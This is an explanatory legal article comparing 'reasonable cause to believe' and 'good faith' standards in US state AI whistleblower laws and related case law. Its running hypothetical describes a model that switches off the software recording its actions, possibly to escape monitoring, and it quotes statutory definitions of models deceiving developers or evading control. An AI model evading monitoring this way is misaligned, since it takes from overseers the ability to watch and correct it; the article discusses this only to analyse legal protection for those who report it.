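# "Reasonable cause to believe" and "good faith": what an AI whistleblower must believe to be protected

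## What a belief standard is and what it decides

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. Whistleblower laws forbid the employer to retaliate, which means punishing that person for the report, whether by dismissal, demotion or something less severe. Most of these laws protect the employee only if they held a certain kind of belief about what they reported. This requirement is called the belief standard. When a report turns out to be wrong, the belief standard decides whether the law still protects the employee who made it.

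The two main belief standards in this area are "reasonable cause to believe" and "good faith", and recent American state laws on advanced AI use both. The California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* apply them to certain employees of companies that train the largest AI models. These employees need "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected from retaliation, and a belief held "in good faith" to use an anonymous channel inside the company. Connecticut's 2026 law makes the same distinction, according to summaries by two law firms, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) and Ogletree Deakins.

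### The parts of a retaliation claim

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes. According to OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025), all 25 share four elements. The employee must have made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that meets the law's conditions; the employer must have known about it; the employer must have punished the employee; and the disclosure must have helped cause the punishment. OSHA uses the wider term "protected activity" for the first element, which also covers acts such as testifying or refusing unsafe work.

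Knowledge and punishment are fairly easy to grasp. An employer's suspicion counts as knowledge, and an investigator can infer it. OSHA's manual for investigators gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, which the employer can easily guess came from the only lathe operator. Punishment means any action that could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting.

The causal link is where the statutes differ. Three of the 25 demand "but-for" causation: the employee must show that the employer would not have acted without the report. Six environmental statutes ask whether the report was a motivating factor, which OSHA takes to mean a substantial one. The other sixteen use a test called "contributing factor", which is easier on the employee, and California's AI law uses it too. (The whistleblower section of the Illinois act has no such clause.)

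The contributing-factor test has two steps. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not, the ordinary civil standard, a factor that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". The report need not be the main factor. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing if the employee had never reported. OSHA explains "clear and convincing" as highly probable or reasonably certain.

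The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) shows how much this helps. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the securities firm UBS, told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his research. UBS fired him shortly afterwards, despite a recent strong review. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law contains no such requirement. Murray had to prove that his report contributed to the firing, but not that anyone bore him ill will.

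None of this help extends to the first part of the claim, which includes the belief standard. A disclosure is protected only if the employee's belief meets that standard. If it doesn't, the employer's reasons for the punishment no longer matter. The claim would fail even if the employee had a termination letter in which the manager gave the employee's report as the reason for the firing, which is OSHA's example of direct proof of causation.

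A health physicist at General Electric lost this way in *Bordell v. General Electric Co* (1996), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. He told his superiors that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation to trigger mandatory reporting to the US Department of Energy. Dissatisfied with their response, he went to the Department himself. General Electric suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that. He conceded that the company had not broken any law or rule, but argued that his reasonable belief was enough. The court held that New York's statute at the time required an actual violation, so it upheld the dismissal of his claim. The timing of his suspension and firing would have been good evidence of retaliation, but the case ended before that question was considered.

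The belief standard can be confused with a finding that OSHA makes in similar words. Suppose a roofer reports missing fall protection, her employer suspends her, and she complains to OSHA about the suspension. The belief standard applies to what she thought about the fall protection. OSHA also uses the words "reasonable cause to believe" for its own conclusion, after investigating, that unlawful retaliation took place. That conclusion is an investigator's judgment of the evidence and is separate from what the roofer believed when she made her report.

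### Sincerity, reasonableness and motive

A whistleblower's report raises three separate questions, which people often confuse when describing what a whistleblower must believe: whether the employee sincerely believed it, whether that belief was reasonable given what the employee knew, and why the employee reported it. An engineer who is bitter about a lost promotion may report a real and well-documented danger, with a sincere and reasonable belief but a poor motive. A colleague with no grievance may sincerely believe there is a danger without having good grounds for that belief.

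"Reasonable cause to believe", like "reasonable belief", requires that the employee sincerely believed what they reported and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge could have believed it too. The employee's motive is not part of the test.

"Good faith" is harder to define because it has two meanings. One is honest belief, which means the employee sincerely believed what they reported, whether or not the belief was reasonable. The other is proper motive, which means the employee reported for an acceptable reason and not from spite or for gain. An employee can have good faith in either sense without having it in the other.

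Michigan's courts considered the second meaning for years. A Michigan Bar Journal article, *Whistleblowers' Protection Act* (2009), described good faith as an intent to inform the public rather than "personal vindictiveness", and noted that courts had rejected claims from employees whose only aim was to keep their jobs or retaliate for criticism. In *Whitman v. City of Burton* (2013), the Michigan Supreme Court reversed a lower appeals court that had ruled against a police chief, Bruce Whitman, on the ground that he had acted for his own financial interest and not to protect the public. The Supreme Court found nothing in the statute about an employee's motivation and sent the question of causation back to the lower court. In *Whitman v. City of Burton* (2016), an order in the same case, the court also struck out a holding that the employee's conduct must objectively advance the public interest.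 Britain has also had a long dispute over motive.

Even specialists mix these terms. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It would protect, among other things, reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be an AI security vulnerability or violation. The National Whistleblower Center (2025), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said this clause protects anyone who "believes in good faith that there could be a violation". It refers to "a reasonable belief" in the next paragraph, and in the one after that it quotes a 1993 appeals court decision, *Passaic Valley Sewerage Commissioners*, as a full explanation of "the good faith standard".

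The Center is right on its main point, that an employee would not have to prove a violation. That is true under both an honest-belief standard and a reasonable-belief standard, which is probably why the two are so easy to confuse. But the Center's explanation omits the bill's requirement that the belief be reasonable, so someone who read only that explanation could conclude that sincerity was enough.

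The same slip appears elsewhere. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says the bill requires only that whistleblowers act in good faith. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises California for requiring more than "a good faith belief or concern" and calls this a departure from standard whistleblower law, although much federal whistleblower law requires a reasonable belief. OSHA's manual uses the phrase "a good faith, reasonable belief" and shortens it to "reasonable belief" in the next sentence. That usage is defensible, since a reasonable belief must also be honest, but it does not help a reader work out whether good faith alone is enough.

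### Five standards, from easiest to hardest

Suppose an engineer at an AI company reports that the company hid a dangerous test result it was legally required to file with a regulator. The table shows how each of the five main standards applies to this allegation.

| Standard | A report that passes it and fails the next |
|---|---|
| Not known to be false | The engineer passes on a rumour that the company hid the result, with no view on whether the rumour is true. |
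| Honest belief | The engineer is convinced, because the results page has vanished from the company's internal site, but has read an email explaining that the page moved. |
| Reasonable belief | The engineer finds a message telling a colleague to leave the result out of the filing. It is reasonable to see this as evidence of a violation, but the engineer does not know whether the colleague obeyed. |
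| Reasonable belief that the information is substantially true | The engineer checks the filing and the result is missing. It later emerges that the company had filed it separately the day before. |
| Actual violation | The company never filed the result. No harder standard remains to fail. |

Each of these has a counterpart or near counterpart in real law. The Michigan Legislature's *Act 469 of 1980*, the statute in Whitman's case, protects an employee who reports a violation or suspected violation to a public body "unless the employee knows that the report is false". Illinois's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees in every industry, appears to require honest belief. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* contrasts the Illinois statute's "good faith belief" in a danger to health or safety with the "reasonable cause" in an early draft of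 California's AI law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) reprints a provision of the 2009 economic stimulus act that uses a reasonable belief standard. It covers information that an employee of a body receiving stimulus money "reasonably believes is evidence of" such things as gross waste or a substantial danger to public health. The employee must also show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the reprisal, and the employer can answer with clear and convincing evidence. By contrast, a federal law on asbestos in schools, in the same compilation, protects people who provide information "relating to a potential violation" and has no wording on what they must believe.

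The step from reasonable belief to substantial truth is the smallest of the four, and many writers ignore it. The two standards differ in what the employee must believe. Under the stimulus act, the employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of a wrong, and evidence can point to something that did not happen. New York's law for public employees, which the New York Court of Appeals quoted in the General Electric case, requires the employee to believe both that the information is true and that it amounts to improper government action. Yet the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* gives reasonable cause to believe "that the allegations are true" as the typical test, and a guide from AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, defines its "reasonable belief standard" in much the same way. The two standards would give the same result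 in many cases, but not for an employee who holds one worrying document and says openly that they lack the rest of the facts.

An actual-violation rule tests the facts rather than the employee's mind, so strictly speaking it is not a belief standard. An employee who guessed correctly could satisfy it. It still belongs at the hard end of the range, because an employee can take every care and fail. New York dropped the rule for private employers in an amendment in force since January 2022, and their employees now need only "reasonably believe" that there is a violation or a substantial danger, as the law firm Proskauer explains. A New York court still applied the old rule in a later appeal, which FindLaw reproduces. It dismissed a claim against the charity Volunteers of America because the plaintiff had no admissible evidence of an actual violation, as opposed to a reasonable belief in one.

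The requirement of an actual violation still applies in some other cases. OSHA applies it to truck drivers who refuse to drive because they believe the trip would break a safety regulation. They are protected only if the trip really would have been unlawful. Michigan has a claim, separate from its statute, for employees punished for trying to prevent or remedy a violation of law. A decision that the State Bar of Michigan summarises requires such an employee to show both that the law "was or would have been violated" and that they believed so "reasonably and in good faith". This is harder to meet than any standard in the table, although Michigan's 1980 act sets one of the most lenient.

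### Early reports and mistaken ones

Choosing among these standards means deciding who should bear the harm of a mistaken report. Under a low standard, employees can speak early and with little evidence. Some of those reports will be wrong, and then the company spends time on an investigation and colleagues may be wrongly suspected. Confidential information may also leave the company. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies obtain a rival's trade secrets by hiring away its staff. That concern is at least as much about which subjects and recipients a law should cover as about what the employee must believe.

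A high standard puts the risk on the employee. In a passage that the National Whistleblower Center quotes, the judges in *Passaic Valley* reasoned that requiring a complaint to survive later scrutiny to earn protection would "chill employee initiatives" to bring problems to light. Evidence also tends to build up over time, so an employee who speaks early, when more harm can still be prevented, usually has less of it. Waiting for better evidence makes the employee safer in court but delays the warning. An employee who speaks early and turns out to be wrong may, like the physicist at General Electric, have no claim at all.

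## What the state AI laws require an employee to believe

The protection for an employee whose warning about AI turns out to be wrong depends on which state's law governs the job. California, Connecticut and Illinois have whistleblower rules written for the largest AI developers. New York regulates those developers but has no such rules, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

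Suppose a safety evaluator at one of these companies tests new models before release. In one test, the model switches off the program that records its actions. The logs are consistent with either a deliberate attempt to escape monitoring or a fault in the test software. The evaluator reports the result inside the company. When that leads to no action, she writes to the state's attorney general. The company works out that she made both reports and demotes her. This happens in 2027, when every law described below is in force.

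### California's two standards

California's rules are part of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act's employee provisions are in sections 1107 and 1107.1, which it added to the Labor Code.

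Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee". According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
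- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The evaluator almost certainly qualifies as a covered employee, but coverage is less certain for other staff. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a broad reading that would include anyone who works on information security and a narrow one that might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Neither reading covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill had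 narrowed eligibility.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.

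Subdivision (a) of section 1107.1, reproduced on FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for disclosing information. To be protected, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses" either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee may take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent these disclosures.

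Subdivision (e)(1) requires only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to provide the anonymous channel. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only one company that met both the computing and revenue tests, OpenAI, though the list may well be longer now. A covered employee may use the channel if the employee "believes in good faith that the information indicates" a danger or violation of the same two kinds. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. Each quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

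Subdivision (a) also requires that the information "disclose" the danger, while (e)(1) requires only that it "indicate" the danger. A court might treat these verbs as synonyms. If it did not, employees could use the (e)(1) channel with weaker evidence as well as less reasonable beliefs.

LawAI points out that the two standards leave a gap in protection. An employee who makes an anonymous report in good faith, but without reasonable cause, has used the channel as the law allows, yet has no claim under subdivision (a) if the company identifies and punishes them. In the same analysis, LawAI praises SB 53 because it "clearly prohibits retaliation" against people qualified to use the channel. By LawAI's own reasoning, that is true only of those who also have reasonable cause.

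An anonymous reporter runs a realistic risk of being identified. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who made a report, and that a company can reduce the number of possible reporters by opening the channel only to covered employees. Very few people would have seen the evaluator's logs, so she is in much the same position as the lone lathe operator in OSHA's example.

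### How wide the California gap is

If belief were the only issue, the gap would be narrow. It would include only an employee who sincerely believes something that no reasonable person with her knowledge could believe. The evaluator with ambiguous logs is outside it, because a reasonable evaluator could believe the more worrying explanation. However, if an engineer had shown her the faulty line of code, corrected it and rerun the test without incident, and she was still convinced that the model had acted deliberately, she could use the channel but would probably have no claim under (a).

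The definition of catastrophic risk widens the gap, because an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that every part of it is met. The evaluator may reasonably believe that the model tried to escape monitoring and still lack reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people could die in one incident as a result. LawAI calls the definition "a high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and worries that it will deter whistleblowers. On its reading, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, and a risk of hundreds of deaths that happened separately and at different times might not be either. An employee can sincerely believe that a danger is large enough but be unable to give good grounds for that estimate, particularly since so few people have experience making one.

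A suspected violation is usually easier to support than a catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the company promised in its framework to run a second test whenever monitoring failed, and managers skipped that test, the evaluator could compare the promise with what happened, without having to estimate how many people might die. Other violations that LawAI lists include false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

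California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also covers reports of violations, and it protects all employees. But it does not close the gap, because it applies only to violations of law and uses the same phrase as SB 53, "reasonable cause to believe" (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). Neither statute would protect an employee whose belief is honest but unreasonable. Because the two statutes share this wording, judges will probably use earlier cases on section 1102.5 to interpret SB 53.

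The older statute, section 1102.5, does help the evaluator in other ways. Unlike section 1107.1, it expressly applies whether or not the disclosure was part of her job. Reporting test results is an evaluator's job, so without that wording a company could argue that a routine work report is not a disclosure. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation based on the employer's belief that an employee disclosed something, which could help a colleague whom the company wrongly blamed for an anonymous report. A court or the state's Labor Commissioner can order the employer to pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

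However, Section 1102.5 does not protect her if her employer acts against her for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, which logs from an unreleased model could easily contain. Section 1107.1 has no such exception.

If the evaluator has reasonable cause, her position under SB 53 is fairly strong. In court she can use the contributing-factor test and, if she wins, ask for attorney's fees. She can also ask for a temporary order before trial. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and must grant an order if "reasonable cause exists to believe a violation has occurred". As with OSHA's findings, this phrase refers to the evidence of retaliation, not to what she believed about the model.

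Someone in the gap could still argue that the company violated subdivision (e)(1), which requires a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A company that unmasks and punishes the people who use its channel has arguably failed to provide one. The right to attorney's fees applies to violations of any part of section 1107.1, which suggests that employees can sue over (e)(1) too. But only subdivision (a) mentions retaliation, and it has its own condition. A judge may well decide that the legislature meant that condition to apply.

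### Connecticut: a ban on policies that permit retaliation

Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Public Act 26-15, 2026) has the same split. A covered employee may use a large frontier developer's anonymous channel to report information that the employee believes "in good faith" indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk, but the clause on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". The section took effect on October 1, 2026, and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up the channel.

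That clause is much weaker than California's, which forbids retaliation itself. Connecticut only forbids a frontier developer to have a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation. If a company's handbook promises never to punish whistleblowers but a manager demotes the evaluator in anger, it is hard to say which provision the company has broken. The attorney general might argue that a pattern of such demotions amounts to a policy, but a single demotion would be a difficult case.

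The clause also seems to contain a drafting error. California's law lists managers, and covered employees with authority to investigate, as people who may receive a report. Connecticut's version instead bars policies that allow these people to retaliate, and it has no list of recipients. The omission helps employees in one respect, because a company could not easily argue that a report went to the wrong person.

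Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk does not include a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and the evaluator's result fits the remaining categories less well. Her best option is to call it a cyberattack, which the act defines as exceeding one's authorised access to a system and impairing data, a program or the system itself. A model that shuts down a monitoring program without permission arguably does both. She would still need reasonable cause to connect that behaviour to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition of a covered employee does include people responsible for the risk of losing control of a model, so some employees qualify because they are responsible for a risk that they may not be able to report under the act.

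The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, and it goes to the state. The attorney general can sue for it and can also seek an injunction. Section 2 does not give the employee a right to sue, but it does not expressly rule one out either. Section 1 of the same act, on AI subscriptions, does expressly rule out a private right to sue. A lawyer could argue from that difference that the employee can sue under section 2, but the evaluator should not count on that argument succeeding.

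She would more likely sue under Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, which Public Act 26-15 mentions. Its standard is very low. According to Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023), it protects an employee who reports a violation or suspected violation of law to a public body, unless the employee "knows that such report is false". Michigan's 1980 act has nearly the same rule. A Connecticut employee has 90 days to sue, starting from the violation or the end of any administrative process, and can win back a job, lost wages and benefits. An employer that wins can recover its attorney's fees only if the employee brought or conducted the case in bad faith.

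This statute protects the evaluator's letter to the attorney general but not her internal report, because a private company is not a public body. The letter is protected even if an engineer has already explained the fault to her and she refuses to accept the explanation. But she must allege a violation of some law, and nothing in section 2 of Public Act 26-15 makes it illegal to build a dangerous model. If she writes only that the model is dangerous, she can rely only on a clause about company policies and a $1,000 penalty.

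### Illinois: an easier standard for employees who sue

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's wording. It has the same two standards, in section 20(a) on retaliation and section 20(e)(1) on the anonymous channel. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control. The act also adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who may receive a report.

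The act's enforcement is very different from California's. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for certain failures, such as not publishing a required document or not reporting an incident. Section 20(a) forbids the company to demote the evaluator, but the act sets no penalty for retaliation and expressly creates no private right of action, so she can't sue under it. The section may still help her in a dispute over a confidentiality agreement, since it also forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures.

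She can sue under the state's general statute, the Illinois Whistleblower Act. LegiScan's *IL HB5561* summarises an amendment, in force since January 2025, that protects employees who have a "good faith belief" that their employer is breaking the law or endangering public health or safety. The amendment added remedies and allowed the attorney general to bring or join a case. Employees also have a private right of action, as the National Law Review explains. An older version of the statute, which Justia reproduces, already allowed reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation that included attorney's fees.

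In Illinois, the result is the reverse of California's. An employee who goes to court will probably rely on the easier standard, because the statute with the stricter one gives employees no right to sue. The Whistleblower Act is also broader in subject matter, covering a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" with no minimum number of deaths. The evaluator would not have to show that the model could kill more than 50 people, or that she belongs to the small group of covered employees.

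The statute also covers both of her reports, because it protects disclosures to a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member, and to a government agency. An anonymous report might first reach someone in the legal department who is none of these. But the AI act requires the company to share such reports with its officers and directors every quarter, so she could argue that she had disclosed the result to them.

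How easily an employee can meet this standard depends on how Illinois judges interpret "good faith". Illinois Lawyer Now (2025) says the statute protects employees who refuse to take part in wrongdoing if they have an "honest and reasonable perception of illegality", even a mistaken one. If judges also required employees who make reports to have a reasonable belief, the difference from California would mostly disappear.

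The wording of both statutes counts against that reading. The Whistleblower Act's section on reports uses "good faith belief", but the section just before it, as the Illinois General Assembly publishes it, still uses "reasonable cause to believe", which dates from 2004. Two different phrases in neighbouring sections are unlikely to mean the same thing. The AI act excuses a company's false statement about risk if the statement was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The second condition would be unnecessary if good faith already included it. On this evidence, the evaluator who refused to accept the engineer's explanation would have a real chance in Illinois but would probably lose in California.

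### Whether Illinois section 15(e) covers a mistaken report

The Illinois AI act also adds paragraph 15(e) to the Whistleblower Act. It forbids retaliation when an employee discloses, or threatens to disclose, "in good faith any violation" of the AI act. In the older paragraphs, "good faith" describes the employee's belief, but in 15(e) it describes the disclosure of a violation, and the paragraph doesn't mention a belief that there was one.

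Read literally, 15(e) does not cover a mistaken report, because there was no violation to disclose. New York's highest court read an earlier New York statute this way in the General Electric case. "Good faith" would then serve some other purpose, most likely to require a proper motive. An employee would have to be right and have an acceptable reason for reporting.

There are reasons to read 15(e) more generously. Lawmakers presumably added it to help AI whistleblowers, and it would be odd to set a harder test for those whistleblowers than for everyone else. The drafters may also have copied the wording from paragraph 15(d), which has the same form but concerns an unrelated statute, without considering mistaken reports.

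This hardly matters for the evaluator. The AI act is a state law, so the older paragraphs already protect her if she believes in good faith that the company has broken it and tells a supervisor or the attorney general. It matters more for an employee who goes to the press. The older paragraphs list who may receive a report, but 15(e) has no list, so it may cover a disclosure to a journalist. If it also covered mistaken reports, an employee could wrongly accuse a company in a newspaper and be protected just because she was sincere. Judges may be reluctant to allow that, which makes the literal reading somewhat more likely.

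An employer could also argue that only the attorney general can enforce 15(e), because the public act that created it states that the act creates no private right of action. The employee could answer that the right to sue comes from the Whistleblower Act itself. The employer's objection is weak for claims under the older paragraphs, because the AI act expressly leaves the Whistleblower Act intact.

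Another apparent drafting error could expose the evaluator's letter to the attorney general to public records requests. The AI act exempts covered employees' reports from these requests, but it refers to reports "made under Section 30", and the whistleblower section is section 20. Other exemptions might still keep her letter private, but she cannot rely on the one that lawmakers seem to have intended.

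### New York: a clause that never became law

New York came close to having a similar provision. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, contained a section on employees when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on March 27, 2025. It forbade retaliation if an employee had "reasonable cause to believe" that a large developer's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The section also covered contractors, unpaid advisors and corporate officers. Employees could report to the developer or directly to the attorney general, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had obeyed the law. An employee who suffered retaliation could receive up to $10,000.

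Sources disagree about when lawmakers removed this section. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, attributes the removal to the amended act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. The legislative record points to an earlier date. The New York State Senate publishes the version that the legislature passed on June 12, 2025, as bill 6953-B, and that version has no section on employees. Open States dates it to June 9. Gounardes's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), gives the same bill number for the act that Hochul signed in December 2025. Lawmakers therefore dropped the protection within about ten weeks of the bill's introduction, and it was never law. The 2026 amendment replaced the whole act and did not restore the protection.

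New York employees can still rely on section 740 of the Labor Law, a general whistleblower statute that has used a reasonable-belief standard since 2022. It covers suspected violations of law and, in the text published by the New York State Senate, any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The standard is essentially the same as California's reasonable cause, so an honest but unreasonable belief is not enough. Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, whether or not reporting is part of their job.

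Section 740 is broader in several respects than the clause that lawmakers dropped. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI says it can cover serious harm to even one person. Proskauer says it has covered independent contractors and former employees since its expansion. Employees now have two years to sue, according to JD Supra, and USLegal lists an injunction and reinstatement among the remedies. Once the amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a reasonable belief that a company has broken the Act's transparency rules will also qualify under section 740.

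The lost clause would have helped most with the order of reporting. Section 740 generally protects a report to a public body only if the employee first made a "good faith effort" to notify the employer (Case Western Reserve University, *NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025). California has no such requirement. New York's statute makes exceptions, for example when the danger to the public is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it. "Good faith" here describes how seriously the employee tried to tell the employer, not what she believed or why she reported it.

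The evaluator meets this requirement if she told her manager about the test before she wrote to the attorney general. New York does not require an anonymous channel, but if she used one that the company set up voluntarily, she might later struggle to prove that she made the report. The same test then applies to her belief in both reports. If the logs are ambiguous, she has a good case, because she needs to show only that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. Once the engineer has demonstrated the fault, the evaluator probably has no case.

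The table shows the standard for each route in the four states.

| State and law | Who receives the report | Belief standard | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, § 1107.1(a) | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, or covered employee who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe | Employee can sue; injunction and attorney's fees |
| California, § 1107.1(e)(1) | Anonymous internal channel | Good faith | None stated for this route |
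| California, § 1102.5 (violations only) | Government agency, manager, or employee who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe | Employee can sue; penalty of up to $10,000 paid to the employee |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Not specified | Reasonable cause to believe | Attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $1,000 for the state, but only over a rule, policy or contract |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Anonymous internal channel | Good faith | None stated for this route |
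| Connecticut, § 31-51m (violations only) | Public body | Not known to be false | Employee can sue for job, back pay and benefits |
| Illinois, AI act § 20(a) | State agency, attorney general, federal authority, manager, or covered employee who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe | No stated penalty and no private lawsuit |
| Illinois, AI act § 20(e)(1) | Anonymous internal channel | Good faith | None stated for this route |
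| Illinois, Whistleblower Act § 15(b) and (c) | Government agency, supervisor, officer or board member | Good faith belief | Employee or attorney general can sue |
| New York, Labor Law § 740 | Supervisor, or public body (usually after an effort to notify the employer) | Reasonable belief | Employee can sue within two years; injunction and reinstatement |

An employee cannot choose whichever state's law is most favourable. LawAI points out that California's Labor Code applies only to people with employment contracts under California law, and a company with offices in several states may have staff on different contracts doing the same work. If two evaluators read the same log, rejected the same engineer's explanation and sent the same warning to their managers, the one employed under Illinois law might win a retaliation case that the one employed under California law would lose.

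## How courts decide whether a belief was reasonable

In a California court, the evaluator would have to show that she actually believed her report and that her belief was reasonable. Judges developed this test in cases about accounting, drug trials and workplace harassment, so lawyers will have to argue by analogy in cases about AI models.

### The two steps

The Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board explained the test in full in *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011). The board hears appeals in retaliation cases that begin with a complaint to OSHA. *Sylvester* arose under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the corporate fraud law that Trevor Murray later used against UBS. The act protects an employee who reports conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" violates one of six kinds of federal law, including mail fraud, wire fraud and the rules of the Securities and Exchange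 Commission (SEC).

A Senate report on the act says this phrase means "the normal reasonable person standard", citing *Passaic Valley*, the decision the National Whistleblower Center quoted on good faith.

The employee must first have actually believed there was a violation. If she didn't, she isn't protected, even if the evidence would have convinced someone else. In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, three employees of the funeral company Stewart Enterprises had complained that its computers were miscalculating what customers owed. The law they relied on required an intent to defraud shareholders. But they testified that they never thought the company had made the errors on purpose, and they knew it was correcting accounts by hand while it rewrote the program. The court ruled against them, upholding a finding that they did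 not reasonably believe the company had that intent.

The belief must also be reasonable for someone "in the same factual circumstances with the same training and experience". According to the Review Board, the employee does not have to tell her manager why her belief was reasonable, but what she said at the time may be useful evidence.

In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that a federal employee's belief is not reasonable merely because colleagues share it. John White supervised education services at Nellis Air Force Base. In 1992 the Air Force set new quality standards for the colleges that taught on its bases. White told a meeting of Air Force and college representatives that some of the standards were too burdensome and that the colleges had received too little notice. The Air Force then moved him to another job for 120 days. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which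 hears federal employees' complaints, ruled that he reasonably believed he had exposed gross mismanagement, because he knew the program and colleagues in similar jobs agreed with him.

The court reversed that ruling. It asked whether a "disinterested observer" who had the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee" could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The colleagues' agreement might be relevant, but the Merit Systems Protection Board had to examine the evidence for itself. White finally lost in 2004, when the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that his belief was not reasonable.

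The words "readily ascertainable" mean an employee cannot skip an easy check. If the evaluator could have rerun her test in ten minutes and chose not to, a judge may assume she knew what the second run would have shown. If the rerun needed computing time her manager had refused, she could reasonably rely on the logs she had.

Courts word the test differently. The Federal Circuit asked what an observer could conclude, while the Second Circuit asked in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014) what a reasonable person "would have believed". The difference might matter when the evidence is ambiguous. Many reasonable evaluators could suspect that the model had tried to escape monitoring, but perhaps only a minority would settle on that explanation. Under either wording, judges are supposed to reject a belief without a trial or hearing only if reasonable people could not disagree about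 it.

### When a mistake is still reasonable

Courts consider what the employee knew, or could easily have found out, when she made the report, so the law can protect a report that turns out to be mistaken. In *Sylvester*, the Review Board held that the law can also protect a report of a violation that has not happened yet, if the facts the employee knows make it reasonable to think the violation is likely.

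If an engineer finds the fault in the test software a week after the evaluator writes to the attorney general, his discovery does not make her letter unreasonable. If he had shown her the fault after her internal report but before the letter, a court could find that only the internal report met the standard.

Some mistakes about the law are too large to count as reasonable. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a school district employee was reviewing job applicants' files with her male supervisor and another male employee. The supervisor read out a sexually explicit remark that an applicant had once made and said he didn't know what it meant. The other man said he would explain later, and both chuckled. She complained, and later claimed that the district had punished her for it. Workplace harassment law requires conduct severe or pervasive enough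 to create an abusive working environment, and the justices held that no one could reasonably believe this one incident met that standard. They did not decide whether the law protects reasonable mistakes at all, because she would have lost either way.

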